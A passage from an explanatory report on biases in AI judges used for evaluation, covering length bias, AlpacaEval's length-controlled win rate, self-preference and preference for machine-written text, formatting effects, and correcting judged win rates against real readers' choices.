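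In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested padding on 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list. The researchers had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new list in front of the old one, so a list of five points, for example, became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only 2. The judges called a tie when the two answers were identical, so the weaker judges' errors came from the rephrasing.

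Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that a judge's view of quality has two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

One study tested this by having GPT-4 compare altered versions of its own answers with the originals. Three copies of the same answer pasted together added no information and won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Detailed answers beat the originals, and the originals beat concise ones. Length therefore seemed to help mainly when it brought more information. But the study measured information with a statistic that also rises with word count, so it can't show how much of the extra information was worth reading.

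### The length-controlled win rate

The best-known correction for length comes from the AlpacaEval leaderboard, which uses fixed reference answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

They start with a logistic regression, which adds up several influences on the log-odds of winning and converts the total into a probability:

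$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh(\Delta/s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The model term is the general advantage of the tested model $m$ over the reference model $b$. In the length term, $\Delta$ is how much longer the tested answer is, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so once one answer is much longer than the other, extra words make little difference. The instruction term accounts for some instructions $x$ being harder than others for the reference model, which matters more for some opponents.

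Dubois and colleagues estimate these quantities from the judge's verdicts. They first estimate the difficulty of each instruction, $\gamma_x$, from all the models on the leaderboard, then fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.

Finally, they set $\Delta$ to zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the length term disappears, and the average of the remaining predictions is the length-controlled win rate:

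$$\text{win rate}_{LC} = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

In an invented example, three posts are 200, 100 and 0 words longer than their references, so the length differences have a standard deviation of 100 words. The model term is −0.2, which means the candidate is slightly worse than its reference, and $\phi$ is 0.9.

| Extra words | Length term | Instruction term | Chance of winning | Chance at equal length |
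|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.3 | 72% | 52% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0 | 62% | 45% |
| 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 38% | 38% |
| **Average** | | | **57%** | **45%** |

For the first post, the log-odds are −0.2 + 0.87 + 0.3 = 0.97, which is a 72% chance of winning. Removing the length term lowers the log-odds to 0.1, or 52%, so the candidate is still favored, but only slightly.

On the real leaderboard, the correction made it much harder to gain points by asking for longer answers. GPT-4 Preview's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise to 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible. The length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

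The method also created a new way to cheat. Someone could cut all but a model's good answers to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses to short length and predict many wins at equal length. GPT-4's answers, cut this way, had a raw score of 3.7% but a corrected score of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large length effects, which reduced the corrected score to 12.2%.

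### Did it bring scores closer to human votes?

Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers. Correcting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Hu and colleagues found a much less favourable result when they looked at the win rates themselves. They had people and GPT-4 compare three kinds of GPT-4 answer with AlpacaEval's reference answers:

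| Instruction to the writer | Human votes | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In every row, the raw score is closer to the human one. People disliked the concise answers, perhaps because they left things out, but the regression treated most of those losses as effects of length and corrected for them.

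The two studies are compatible because a correction can improve the ranking of 38 models and still give the wrong percentage for a particular kind of text. An evaluator who wants to know how often readers would choose a post needs that percentage to be right.

Hu and colleagues prefer to compare each answer with a reference of similar length. They had GPT-4 write five sets of references, ranging from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words. With these, the judge's win rates were within about a point of the human ones. But the human scores changed too. The concise answers won 29.6% of human votes instead of 10.8%, because they were no longer compared with long ones. Matching lengths is fair if the length is fixed in advance, as it might be for a post with a word limit, but it can't show whether readers would prefer a longer text.

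### Judges lean in different directions

More recent judges differ in their preference for length. Soumik tested five of them on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. The table shows how many more times each judge picked the longer answer than the shorter one. A negative number means the judge picked the shorter one more often.

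| Judge | Extra picks for the longer answer, out of 50 pairs |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 |
| GPT-4o | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6 |

Claude's tendency to pick shorter answers could be due to chance, but the gap between Claude and Llama is too large for chance to explain. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and each of the five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o could therefore favor a longer answer when it was more complete without favoring expanded answers in general.

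An evaluator who looks only at ordinary pairs can miss such differences. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges on MT-Bench, but the texts in each pair differ in content as well as length.

### Elaboration wins and filler loses

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separated elaboration from content by building answers from true and false statements. Each answer had the same number of statements, and its quality was the number of true ones minus the number of false ones. Some answers were terse, while in others each statement came with a clause that sounded authoritative but added nothing. The researchers made sets of 30 answers, each with five completely correct ones, and had fifteen judges compare every pair in both orders.

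They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model with two additions:

$$\text{log-odds that } a \text{ beats } b = \theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa$$

Here $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and $\kappa$ is the advantage of appearing first. A positive $c$ means the judge favours elaboration, and $c$ was positive for thirteen judges and negative for two. The table shows eight of these judges, along with how many of the five best answers the ranking put in its top five.

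| Judge | Elaboration coefficient $c$ | Best answers found, uncorrected | Best answers found, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.32 | 60% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |
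| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | −0.98 | 12% | 8% |

Elaboration distorted the rankings most with small, cheap judges, which people tend to use for large evaluations. More comparisons didn't help, because the rankings settled on the wrong answers. The strongest judges found all five best answers without correction, although Claude Opus 4.8 judged only one set. Correcting Claude Haiku 4.5 made it slightly worse.

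In a separate test with pairs of equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate answer every time, but padding an answer with obvious filler counted against it. Xu and colleagues conclude that these judges reward answers that appear substantive. That fits the early results, in which GPT-4 mostly resisted repeated lists and pasted copies.

The same pattern appears in speech. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), five AI judges chose a more richly worded clip over a concise one with the same meaning 71% of the time on average. A concise clip lengthened with silence beat the original only 41% of the time. Human listeners shared the judges' preference for richer wording only weakly, choosing it about 55% of the time.

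### Why the verdicts can't reveal the bias

Xu and colleagues show that the correction's estimate of the size of the bias didn't come from the verdicts, even though the corrected results look like a success. Suppose a judge has compared four posts many times, and a Bradley-Terry model gives them the scores in the second column. The other columns show what the posts' true quality would be for three possible values of $c$.

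| Post | Score from verdicts | Quality if $c = 0$ | Quality if $c = 1$ | Quality if $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (terse) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q (terse) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R (elaborate) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| S (elaborate) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the judge has no bias, S is the best post. If $c$ is 1, Q and S are equally good, and if $c$ is 2, Q is the best. All three explanations give the same chance of winning for every pair, because they all add up to the scores in the second column, so the verdicts can't show which is right.

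In general, the score that a post earns from the verdicts is $\theta + cx$. We can add any amount $\delta$ to the quality of every elaborate post and subtract it from $c$ without changing that score:

$$(\theta + \delta x) + (c - \delta)\,x = \theta + c\,x$$

The $\delta$ terms cancel, so the predictions stay the same and $c$ is non-identifiable. Position bias is identifiable because an evaluator can show the same post in both positions, whereas the post's length is fixed.

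Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Every value of $c$ they tried fitted equally well, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest set.

The software still produces a single answer because it starts with an assumption, called a prior, that quality is unrelated to elaboration. The researchers built the experiment's answers to make this true. In simulations where elaborate answers also tended to be better, the correction became less useful as the correlation between quality and elaboration rose. It began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

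On real benchmarks, correcting for length and formatting has both helped and hurt. In one part of LLMBar, where the worse answers are designed to appeal, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, although that answer was better in only 13% of pairs. The correction raised agreement with the correct labels from 58% to 86%, but the researchers had used some of those labels to fit it. On SummEval, a set of machine summaries with human ratings, people tended to rate longer summaries higher, and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

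AlpacaEval's regression avoids this exact problem by giving each model one overall quality term instead of one per answer. This makes it possible to test whether a model wins more often on instructions where its answers are longer. But some answers may be longer because they contain more substance, and the regression would count the effect of that substance as an effect of length too.

### When length is what the reader wants

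Setting the length term to zero assumes that length shouldn't matter to the reader, which is a strange assumption for a score meant to reflect a particular audience. A professional may want experimental details that a general reader finds tiring. Or the professional may be in a hurry while a beginner wants a full explanation, as with the simulated advanced developer and beginner in the study by Itzhak and colleagues.

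Suppose a post is longer than its reference but otherwise equally good. Its length adds 0.7 to its log-odds of winning with real engineers and subtracts 0.5 with real enthusiasts. The AI judge reproduces both preferences but also has a verbosity bias that adds 0.3 to the log-odds for each audience.

| | Engineers | Enthusiasts |
|---|---|---|
| Real readers | 67% | 38% |
| Judge, uncorrected | 73% | 45% |
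| Judge, length effect removed for each audience | 50% | 50% |
| Judge, average length effect removed from both | 65% | 35% |

Removing the whole length effect also removes the difference between the audiences. In this case, the uncorrected scores are much closer to the real figures. Subtracting one average effect from both audiences' scores works well here only because the audiences' real length preferences nearly cancel out. If real enthusiasts also liked the extra length, by 0.5, that correction would give 52% for engineers and 48% for enthusiasts, instead of the real 67% and 62%.

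Real experts don't have one fixed preference for length either. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied two datasets in which researchers had compared pairs of answers to scientific questions, and gave the same pairs to four AI judges, each told that it was an expert in scientific literature synthesis. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when its length advantage rose by one standard deviation, after controlling for its citations and amount of unique content.

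| Who chose | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | −1.2 | +21.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.1 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +11.1 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | +9.4 | +5.9 |
| Skywork Critic 70B | 0.0 | No significant effect |

On SciArena, length had no detectable effect on the experts' choices, so correcting for length would have brought three of the judges closer to the experts. On ResearchQA, the experts favoured longer answers more than any judge did, so the same correction would have moved the judges further from the experts. The ResearchQA result is less certain because it rests on 169 comparisons, against 12,249 for SciArena. All 169 were between the same two models, so the apparent preference for longer answers may partly be a preference for one model's answers.

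Telling a judge to ignore length barely changed its verdicts. On SciArena, each judge gave the same verdict with and without that instruction at least 97% of the time.

A judge may also rely on a stereotype about who likes long texts. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4's explanations for more educated audiences had longer sentences and took longer to read, but this doesn't show that those audiences prefer such explanations. People do seem to like answers that suit them. In *ExPerT* (2026), 16 users rated answers tailored to their stated expertise 4.01 out of 5, compared with 3.59 for untailored ones. But tailoring changes vocabulary and content as well as length, so these ratings don't show how long the answers should be.

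### Testing two lengths with each audience

Xu and colleagues found that an evaluator can measure $c$, a judge's preference for elaboration, by showing the judge the same content at two lengths. The quality terms then cancel, leaving only $c$ and the position effect. If the judge sees both orders and picks the elaborate version 73% of the time, $c$ is about 1. With eight texts in two versions each, the verdicts were typically about 50,000 times as probable under the best estimate of $c$ as under a value one unit away. Without the pairing, no number of comparisons favoured one value of $c$ over another.

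The same design could test each audience. For every paper, an evaluator would prepare a short post, a version about 50% longer with the same facts, and another about 50% longer with more facts from the paper. The judge would compare the short post with each long one, in both orders and under both personas. For 128 papers, that takes 1,024 calls. The results might look like this:

| Longer version | Win rate, simulated engineers | Win rate, simulated enthusiasts |
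|---|---|---|
| Same facts, more words | 70% | 70% |
| More facts | 85% | 55% |

In these invented numbers, the judge favors elaboration equally for both audiences but favors extra facts far more for engineers. A length correction that removed the 30-point gap in the second row would remove a difference in the judge's estimate of what each audience wants to know.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes a prompt that could produce the version with the same facts. With it, GPT-4o is meant to make a text about 50% longer through redundant phrasing, restated examples and elaboration, without adding new claims. Someone would still need to check the results. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample pair about the benefits of exercise that is meant to differ mainly in length, but the longer version also mentions 30 minutes a day and the stress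 hormone cortisol. The paper's method for keeping the comparison fair is still useful. A model rewrites the text to make it longer, then shortens that version, and the judge compares the two rewrites. Because the model wrote both versions, its writing style is less likely to decide the verdict.

Real engineers and enthusiasts should compare the same pairs, because extra words can help readers even when they add no facts. A beginner may understand an idea only after reading it twice. If real enthusiasts chose the elaborate posts 65% of the time, the judge's 70% would be only 5 points too high. If they chose them 40% of the time, the judge would have a serious verbosity bias for that audience.

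Nobody seems to have published this test with reader personas. In the closest study, Bharadwaj and colleagues had people and AI judges compare the same controlled pairs, 100 for each of five features. The AI judges differed from the human majority most on length and vagueness, but neither the judges nor the people were choosing for a particular audience. None of these studies tested PRBench's judge, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, so even the direction of its length bias is unknown. That bias could have affected PRAgent's near-perfect scores, since its posts tend to be longer than those from direct prompting.

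## Do judges favour machine-written text and familiar style?

In a benchmark like PRBench, a model wrote every candidate and a person wrote every reference. If the judge favours machine-written prose, that bias helps the candidate in almost every pair, and swapping the order of the two texts doesn't remove it.

Suppose the two posts in each pair are equally good, so real readers would choose the machine's post half the time. Suppose also that the judge's bias toward machine prose adds 1.0 to that post's log-odds of winning, and that coming first adds another 1.0 while coming second subtracts 1.0. The machine's post then wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Averaging the two orders removes the position bias, but the resulting 69% is still 19 points too high. Testing more papers would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

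The same preference distorts comparisons between two machine systems less. Ignoring position effects, suppose one system writes exactly as well as the human references and another is better by 0.5 in log-odds. Their true win rates are 50% and 62%, but the judge gives them 73% and 82%. Both scores are inflated, yet the better system still leads. With a machine-written reference, most of the advantage would cancel, but the score would no longer show whether either system can beat human writers.

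### Machine prose against human prose

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) measured this preference using 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. Each item had a human description (a shop listing, an abstract or a Wikipedia plot summary) and a machine-written one. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, saw each pair of descriptions in both orders and chose which item to recommend. Thirteen research assistants did a similar task without knowing which descriptions were machine-written. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the machine-written description.

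| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: AI judges | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

People also liked GPT-4's abstracts, so bias explains only part of the judges' 78% preference for them. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) define the bias as the excess over human preference. By that measure, it was 53 points for GPT-4's product descriptions, 17 for its abstracts and zero for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Of the three, abstracts are the most similar to posts about papers. The human baseline is weak, though, because only about six people judged each kind of text.

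Both descriptions in a pair were of the same item, so a judge had no reason to think one item was better. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which the judge treats a description's style as evidence about the item.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers, who didn't know who or what had written each story, found no significant difference on nine of 11 qualities and slightly favoured the machine stories on the other two. The AI judge, a single open-weight model, favoured the machine stories on all 11. On a five-point scale for novelty, people rated the machine stories 0.15 points higher,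 while the judge rated them 0.70 points higher. The two sets of stories answered different writing prompts, which may account for some of the gap.

The literature reviews are a more extreme case. On the usual Elo scale, the expert ratings from Zhao and colleagues imply that a human draft would beat one by GPT-5.2 about 78% of the time, while their Qwen judge's ratings imply that the human draft would almost never win. But the same judge rated the human drafts above those by GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it doesn't always favour machine text.

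Human readers can like machine-written text too. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions that a model had improved. They tended to find the improved versions clearer and more exciting, but were more divided about which version seemed trustworthy or authentic. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers chose human-written and fully machine-written abstracts about equally often, at 27 to 28% each. They most often chose abstracts that a person had written and a model had edited. A high win rate against human text is therefore not enough to show that a judge is biased.

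### Self-preference and familiarity

A narrower possibility is self-preference, where a judge favours text from itself or its model family more than quality explains. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then judge the summaries. If GPT-4's confidence that its own summary beats GPT-3.5's is 70%, GPT-3.5's confidence in its own should be 30%, provided the two models rate quality the same way. The two confidences instead added up to more than 100% for each pair of models. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. Without human ratings, we can't tell how much of that preference reflects better summaries.

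GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries too, and the better a model became at this, the more it favoured its own text. They say this suggests, but does not prove, that recognition causes the preference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose an explanation that doesn't require recognition, which is that judges favour text they find predictable. The standard measure is perplexity. As a model reads a text of $N$ tokens, it gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. If those probabilities are $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$, then

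$$\text{perplexity} = \frac{1}{\sqrt[N]{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N}}.$$

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a text. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. A model tends to generate tokens to which it gives high probability, so it usually assigns low perplexity to its own text.

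Wataoka and colleagues compared judges' choices with human votes on chatbot answers. Most of the judges favoured the lower-perplexity answer, several more strongly than people did. Most did so about equally whether or not they had written one of the answers. Apparent self-preference may therefore be a preference for familiar text, which a model from another company could also have written. The analysis left out GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, because its perplexities weren't available. Several Llama models added later also showed the pattern.

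### Favouritism or better writing?

In that study, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. The pairs where they didn't were probably closer in quality, and even an impartial judge would get more of those wrong, so the 52-point difference reflects ordinary error as well as favouritism.

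*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by using maths, factual and programming questions, where one answer can be right and the other wrong. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the times it chose its own answer, so most of its self-preference was deserved. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one.

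Having the judge reason before its verdict reduced these errors. Some may not have been favouritism, because a judge that has misunderstood a problem might accept the same mistake from another model.

Promotional posts have no correct answer to check, so one option is to keep the texts fixed and vary the judge. In this invented example, models X and Y each write posts, and then X, Y and a group of people compare those posts with human-written ones.

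| Writer | Wins with judge X | Wins with judge Y | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 75% | 55% |
| Y | 60% | 65% | 45% |

Judge X favours its own posts over Y's by 20 points, but judge Y and the people also favour X's posts, by 10 points each. We estimate self-preference as the average win rate when models judge their own posts (72.5%) minus the average when they judge each other's (67.5%), which is 5 points. The judges' overall average is 70%, compared with 50% for people, so the judges' shared taste adds 20 points, a larger bias that we couldn't detect without the last column.

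*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) applied this calculation to the data from Laurito and colleagues. The estimated preference for a model's own text was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Yet all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95% of the time. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question, as the head of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the underlying counts are public.

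Other results on self-preference are mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them. But Żatuchin cites a 2026 study by Yang and others that tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured themselves and nine did the opposite.

Related models may also favour one another. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested how four Qwen-based models rated each other's image captions, and nine of the 12 measurements suggested favouritism. The same bias could affect PRBench, because its judge and the writer that scored 87.0% with simulated professionals are both Qwen models. Two studies that Żatuchin cites estimate that models gain between 3 and 12 points when the judge is from the same family. Even subtracting 12 would leave that writer at 75%, so family bias alone is unlikely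 to explain its wins over people.

### Formatting, labels and language

Some of the judges' preferences are for features that any writer could add. Soumik gave AI judges and people 30 pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and lists. Four of the five judges chose the markdown version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. The people agreed with each other on only about 53% of the pairs, so they had no clear shared preference. Thirty pairs are too few to measure each judge's bias precisely, and the test did not include social media posts, where emoji, line breaks and numbered points might have a similar effect.

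Labels describing who wrote a text can also change a judge's verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Mariorivad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached such labels to answers and stories, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare them. Both judges favoured texts labelled "expert", followed by "human", "LLM" and "unknown". Their explanations didn't attribute the verdicts to the labels, so an evaluator couldn't have detected the labels' influence by reading them.

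Surprisingly, "human" ranks above "LLM" among those labels. A judge can apparently favour the label "human" and still favour machine-like prose, which suggests that its preference for such prose doesn't depend on knowing who wrote it. Hiding the authors' names therefore shouldn't reduce that preference much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, showing the names even reduced self-preference slightly.

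Mentioning a well-known institution in a post can have the same effect as labelling it. For example, the machine-written post about REPA begins by naming KAIST, while the human-written one begins with a slogan. A simulated engineer might give the name too much weight, but the experiment by Mariorivad and colleagues tested only labels that were not part of the text itself.

There is even less evidence on confident tone. In the test by Xu, Zeng and colleagues, most judges favoured statements with authoritative-sounding clauses, but those clauses also made the answers longer. An example from Wataoka and colleagues suggests the opposite preference. A user asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 as judge preferred its own answer with the disclaimer. To isolate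 tone, an evaluator would need to compare hedged and confident versions of the same post at the same length.

The language of an answer can also affect judges' choices. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had seven judges, including GPT-5.1, choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges tended to prefer the English answer even if it was wrong. When the question was in the other language, some judges still preferred the English answer, while others almost always chose the answer in the question's language.

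Familiarity explains only part of this. For one judge comparing English and Chinese answers, the correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, but language still affected the verdict when the difference in perplexity was the same. These were multiple-choice answers rather than prose, but it still makes sense to compare posts in the same language when testing them for a Chinese platform such as RedNote.

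### Technical prose and simulated professionals

Style is especially hard to separate from quality when the judge plays an expert. Consider two sentences that could appear in posts about the same paper:

- "Training takes three hours instead of nine."
- "The framework leverages representational alignment to facilitate substantially accelerated convergence."

The second sentence sounds more technical but leaves out the result, which a working engineer might find irritating. PRBench's professional prompt requires the judge to look for the post that *appears* more rigorous, and the judge might choose this sentence because technical papers contain many like it. The judge can't check either sentence against the paper, so vocabulary is one of the few signs of expertise it has. The expert persona could make this worse, as Szymanski and colleagues suspected when GPT-4 judged clarity as a psychologist.

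In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a study of peer review, AI reviewers favoured machine-written papers, which used longer and more complex words than human-written ones. When a model rephrased human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content, their scores rose. The rephrasing changed several features at once, so vocabulary may not have caused the whole increase.

An evaluator could test a simulated engineer with plain and technical versions of the same post, matched for facts and approximate length. If the judge chose the technical version 80% of the time and real engineers chose it 45% of the time, the professional win rate would reflect how expert a post sounds. The evaluator should also give the same pairs to the broad-audience judge. If it also favoured the technical version, the problem would be the judge's general preference for technical writing rather than the professional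 persona.

### Does direct comparison make the bias worse?

Sood cites an argument by Jeong and others (2025) that comparing two texts directly can amplify some biases relative to scoring each text alone. For example, suppose a machine's style is worth an extra 0.2 points on a five-point scale and the judge gives only whole numbers. Two equally good posts, only one of them in that style, would usually get the same score, which counts as a tie. If the judge had to choose between them instead, the slight difference in style could decide every pair and give the machine a win rate near 100%.

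Panickssery and colleagues used both methods, and their results loosely fit this account. All three models favoured their own summaries in direct comparisons. When they graded one summary at a time, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still showed signs of self-preference, but Llama 2 gave similar grades to summaries from every source. Llama 2 may simply have been poor at grading.

However, grading each text alone doesn't guarantee fairness. Tutone and colleagues used that method, and their judge gave all 100 machine stories a perfect 5 for creativity. If a win rate were calculated from those grades, a human story could at best tie with a machine story.

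Many judges can't grade consistently, which is the case for having them compare answers instead. Sood therefore describes the judge as more like a referee than a ruler. In 49 pairs of answers to the same prompts, GPT-4.1-nano gave both answers the same grade 47% of the time. When its grades differed, they matched GPT-5's ranking in 22 of 26 pairs.

But Sood calculated those rankings from separate grades, so they don't show that direct comparison is more accurate. The coarse grades also helped the judge avoid picking a winner where there was probably little difference. It tied 12 of the 14 pairs in which both answers came from copies of the same system. To settle the question for human and machine posts, one judge would have to both grade and compare the same pairs, and the results of each method would have to be checked against real readers' choices.

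### Other judges, panels and rewriting

The usual remedies work on different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A judge from another family | Favouritism towards the judge's own family | Tastes shared by all families |
| A panel from several families | Preferences that differ between judges | Tastes shared by the panel |
| Rewriting both texts in one style | Differences in wording and format | Differences in content |

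Using a judge from another family is easy and sensible, but it would have changed little in the product experiment, where every model strongly favoured GPT-4's text. Using a panel doesn't remove a bias that all its judges share. If three judges each give machine prose an extra 1.0 in log-odds, their average will also be 1.0 too high.

Agreement within a panel can be misleading. When Zhao and colleagues had two models judge literature reviews, the models agreed with each other more often than with the experts, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models share tastes. *HoWToBench* (2026) found a similar pattern for writing in general. Its five judges' scores correlated well with one another, but those from GLM-4 and GPT-4o correlated very poorly with human ratings.

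Panels are more promising when the main worry is that judges will favour text from their own model families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, had three leading models grade responses, including their own, and found no strong sign of family favouritism. Gemini 3.1 Pro judging alone was the least reliable arrangement. Grading safety is quite different from choosing an engaging post, though. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight when a text is very predictable to it, but they didn't test the idea.

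Rewriting the answers gives more direct evidence of what causes self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of a response affects self-preference, and Żatuchin reports that putting both answers into one style cut the bias in that study by a third to a half. But the study measured bias by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of other models, so it would have missed any preference those models shared with the judge.

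With promotional posts, rewriting can also remove what the evaluator wants to measure. A model that rewrote the human post about REPA in ordinary prose would remove the hook that Chen, Yan and colleagues admired. Rewriting is more useful as a diagnostic. If a machine's win rate fell from 87% to 60% after a model rewrote both posts in each pair, style would account for much of its lead. Real readers could then compare the original posts to show whether they share the judge's preference for that style.

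## How can a simulated win rate be checked and corrected against real readers?

An evaluator can check a simulated win rate by having real members of the audience compare a random sample of the pairs that the AI judge has seen. Their choices show how often the judge is wrong and in which direction. The evaluator can then estimate what the win rate would be if real readers had judged every pair.

### Two kinds of error

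Suppose a judge simulating engineers gives a candidate a win rate of 80%, and real engineers then compare a sample of the same pairs. The judge picks the candidate in 95% of the pairs where the engineers prefer it, so its sensitivity is 0.95. But it picks the reference in only 40% of the pairs where the engineers prefer the reference, so its specificity is 0.40, and it wrongly counts the other 60% as wins for the candidate.

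If $\theta$ is the true win rate with engineers, the judge's observed rate is made up of correct wins and false wins:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.80 + 0.40 - 1}{0.95 + 0.40 - 1} = \frac{0.20}{0.35} \approx 57\%.$$

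Counting over 1,000 pairs confirms this. Engineers prefer the candidate in 571 pairs, and the judge agrees in 543 of them. Engineers prefer the reference in the other 429, and the judge wrongly picks the candidate in 257 of them. The judge therefore gives the candidate 800 wins, or 80%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. If the judge can call ties, the same reasoning works with its average score on each group of pairs, counting a tie as one half.

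The judge in this example agrees with engineers on 71% of pairs, about as often as two human experts agree in some studies. Its score is still 23 points too high, because nearly all of its mistakes favour the candidate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 71% agreement can produce a score that is off by up to 29 points in either direction. Evaluators should therefore report the two rates separately.

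### Why each audience and system needs its own check

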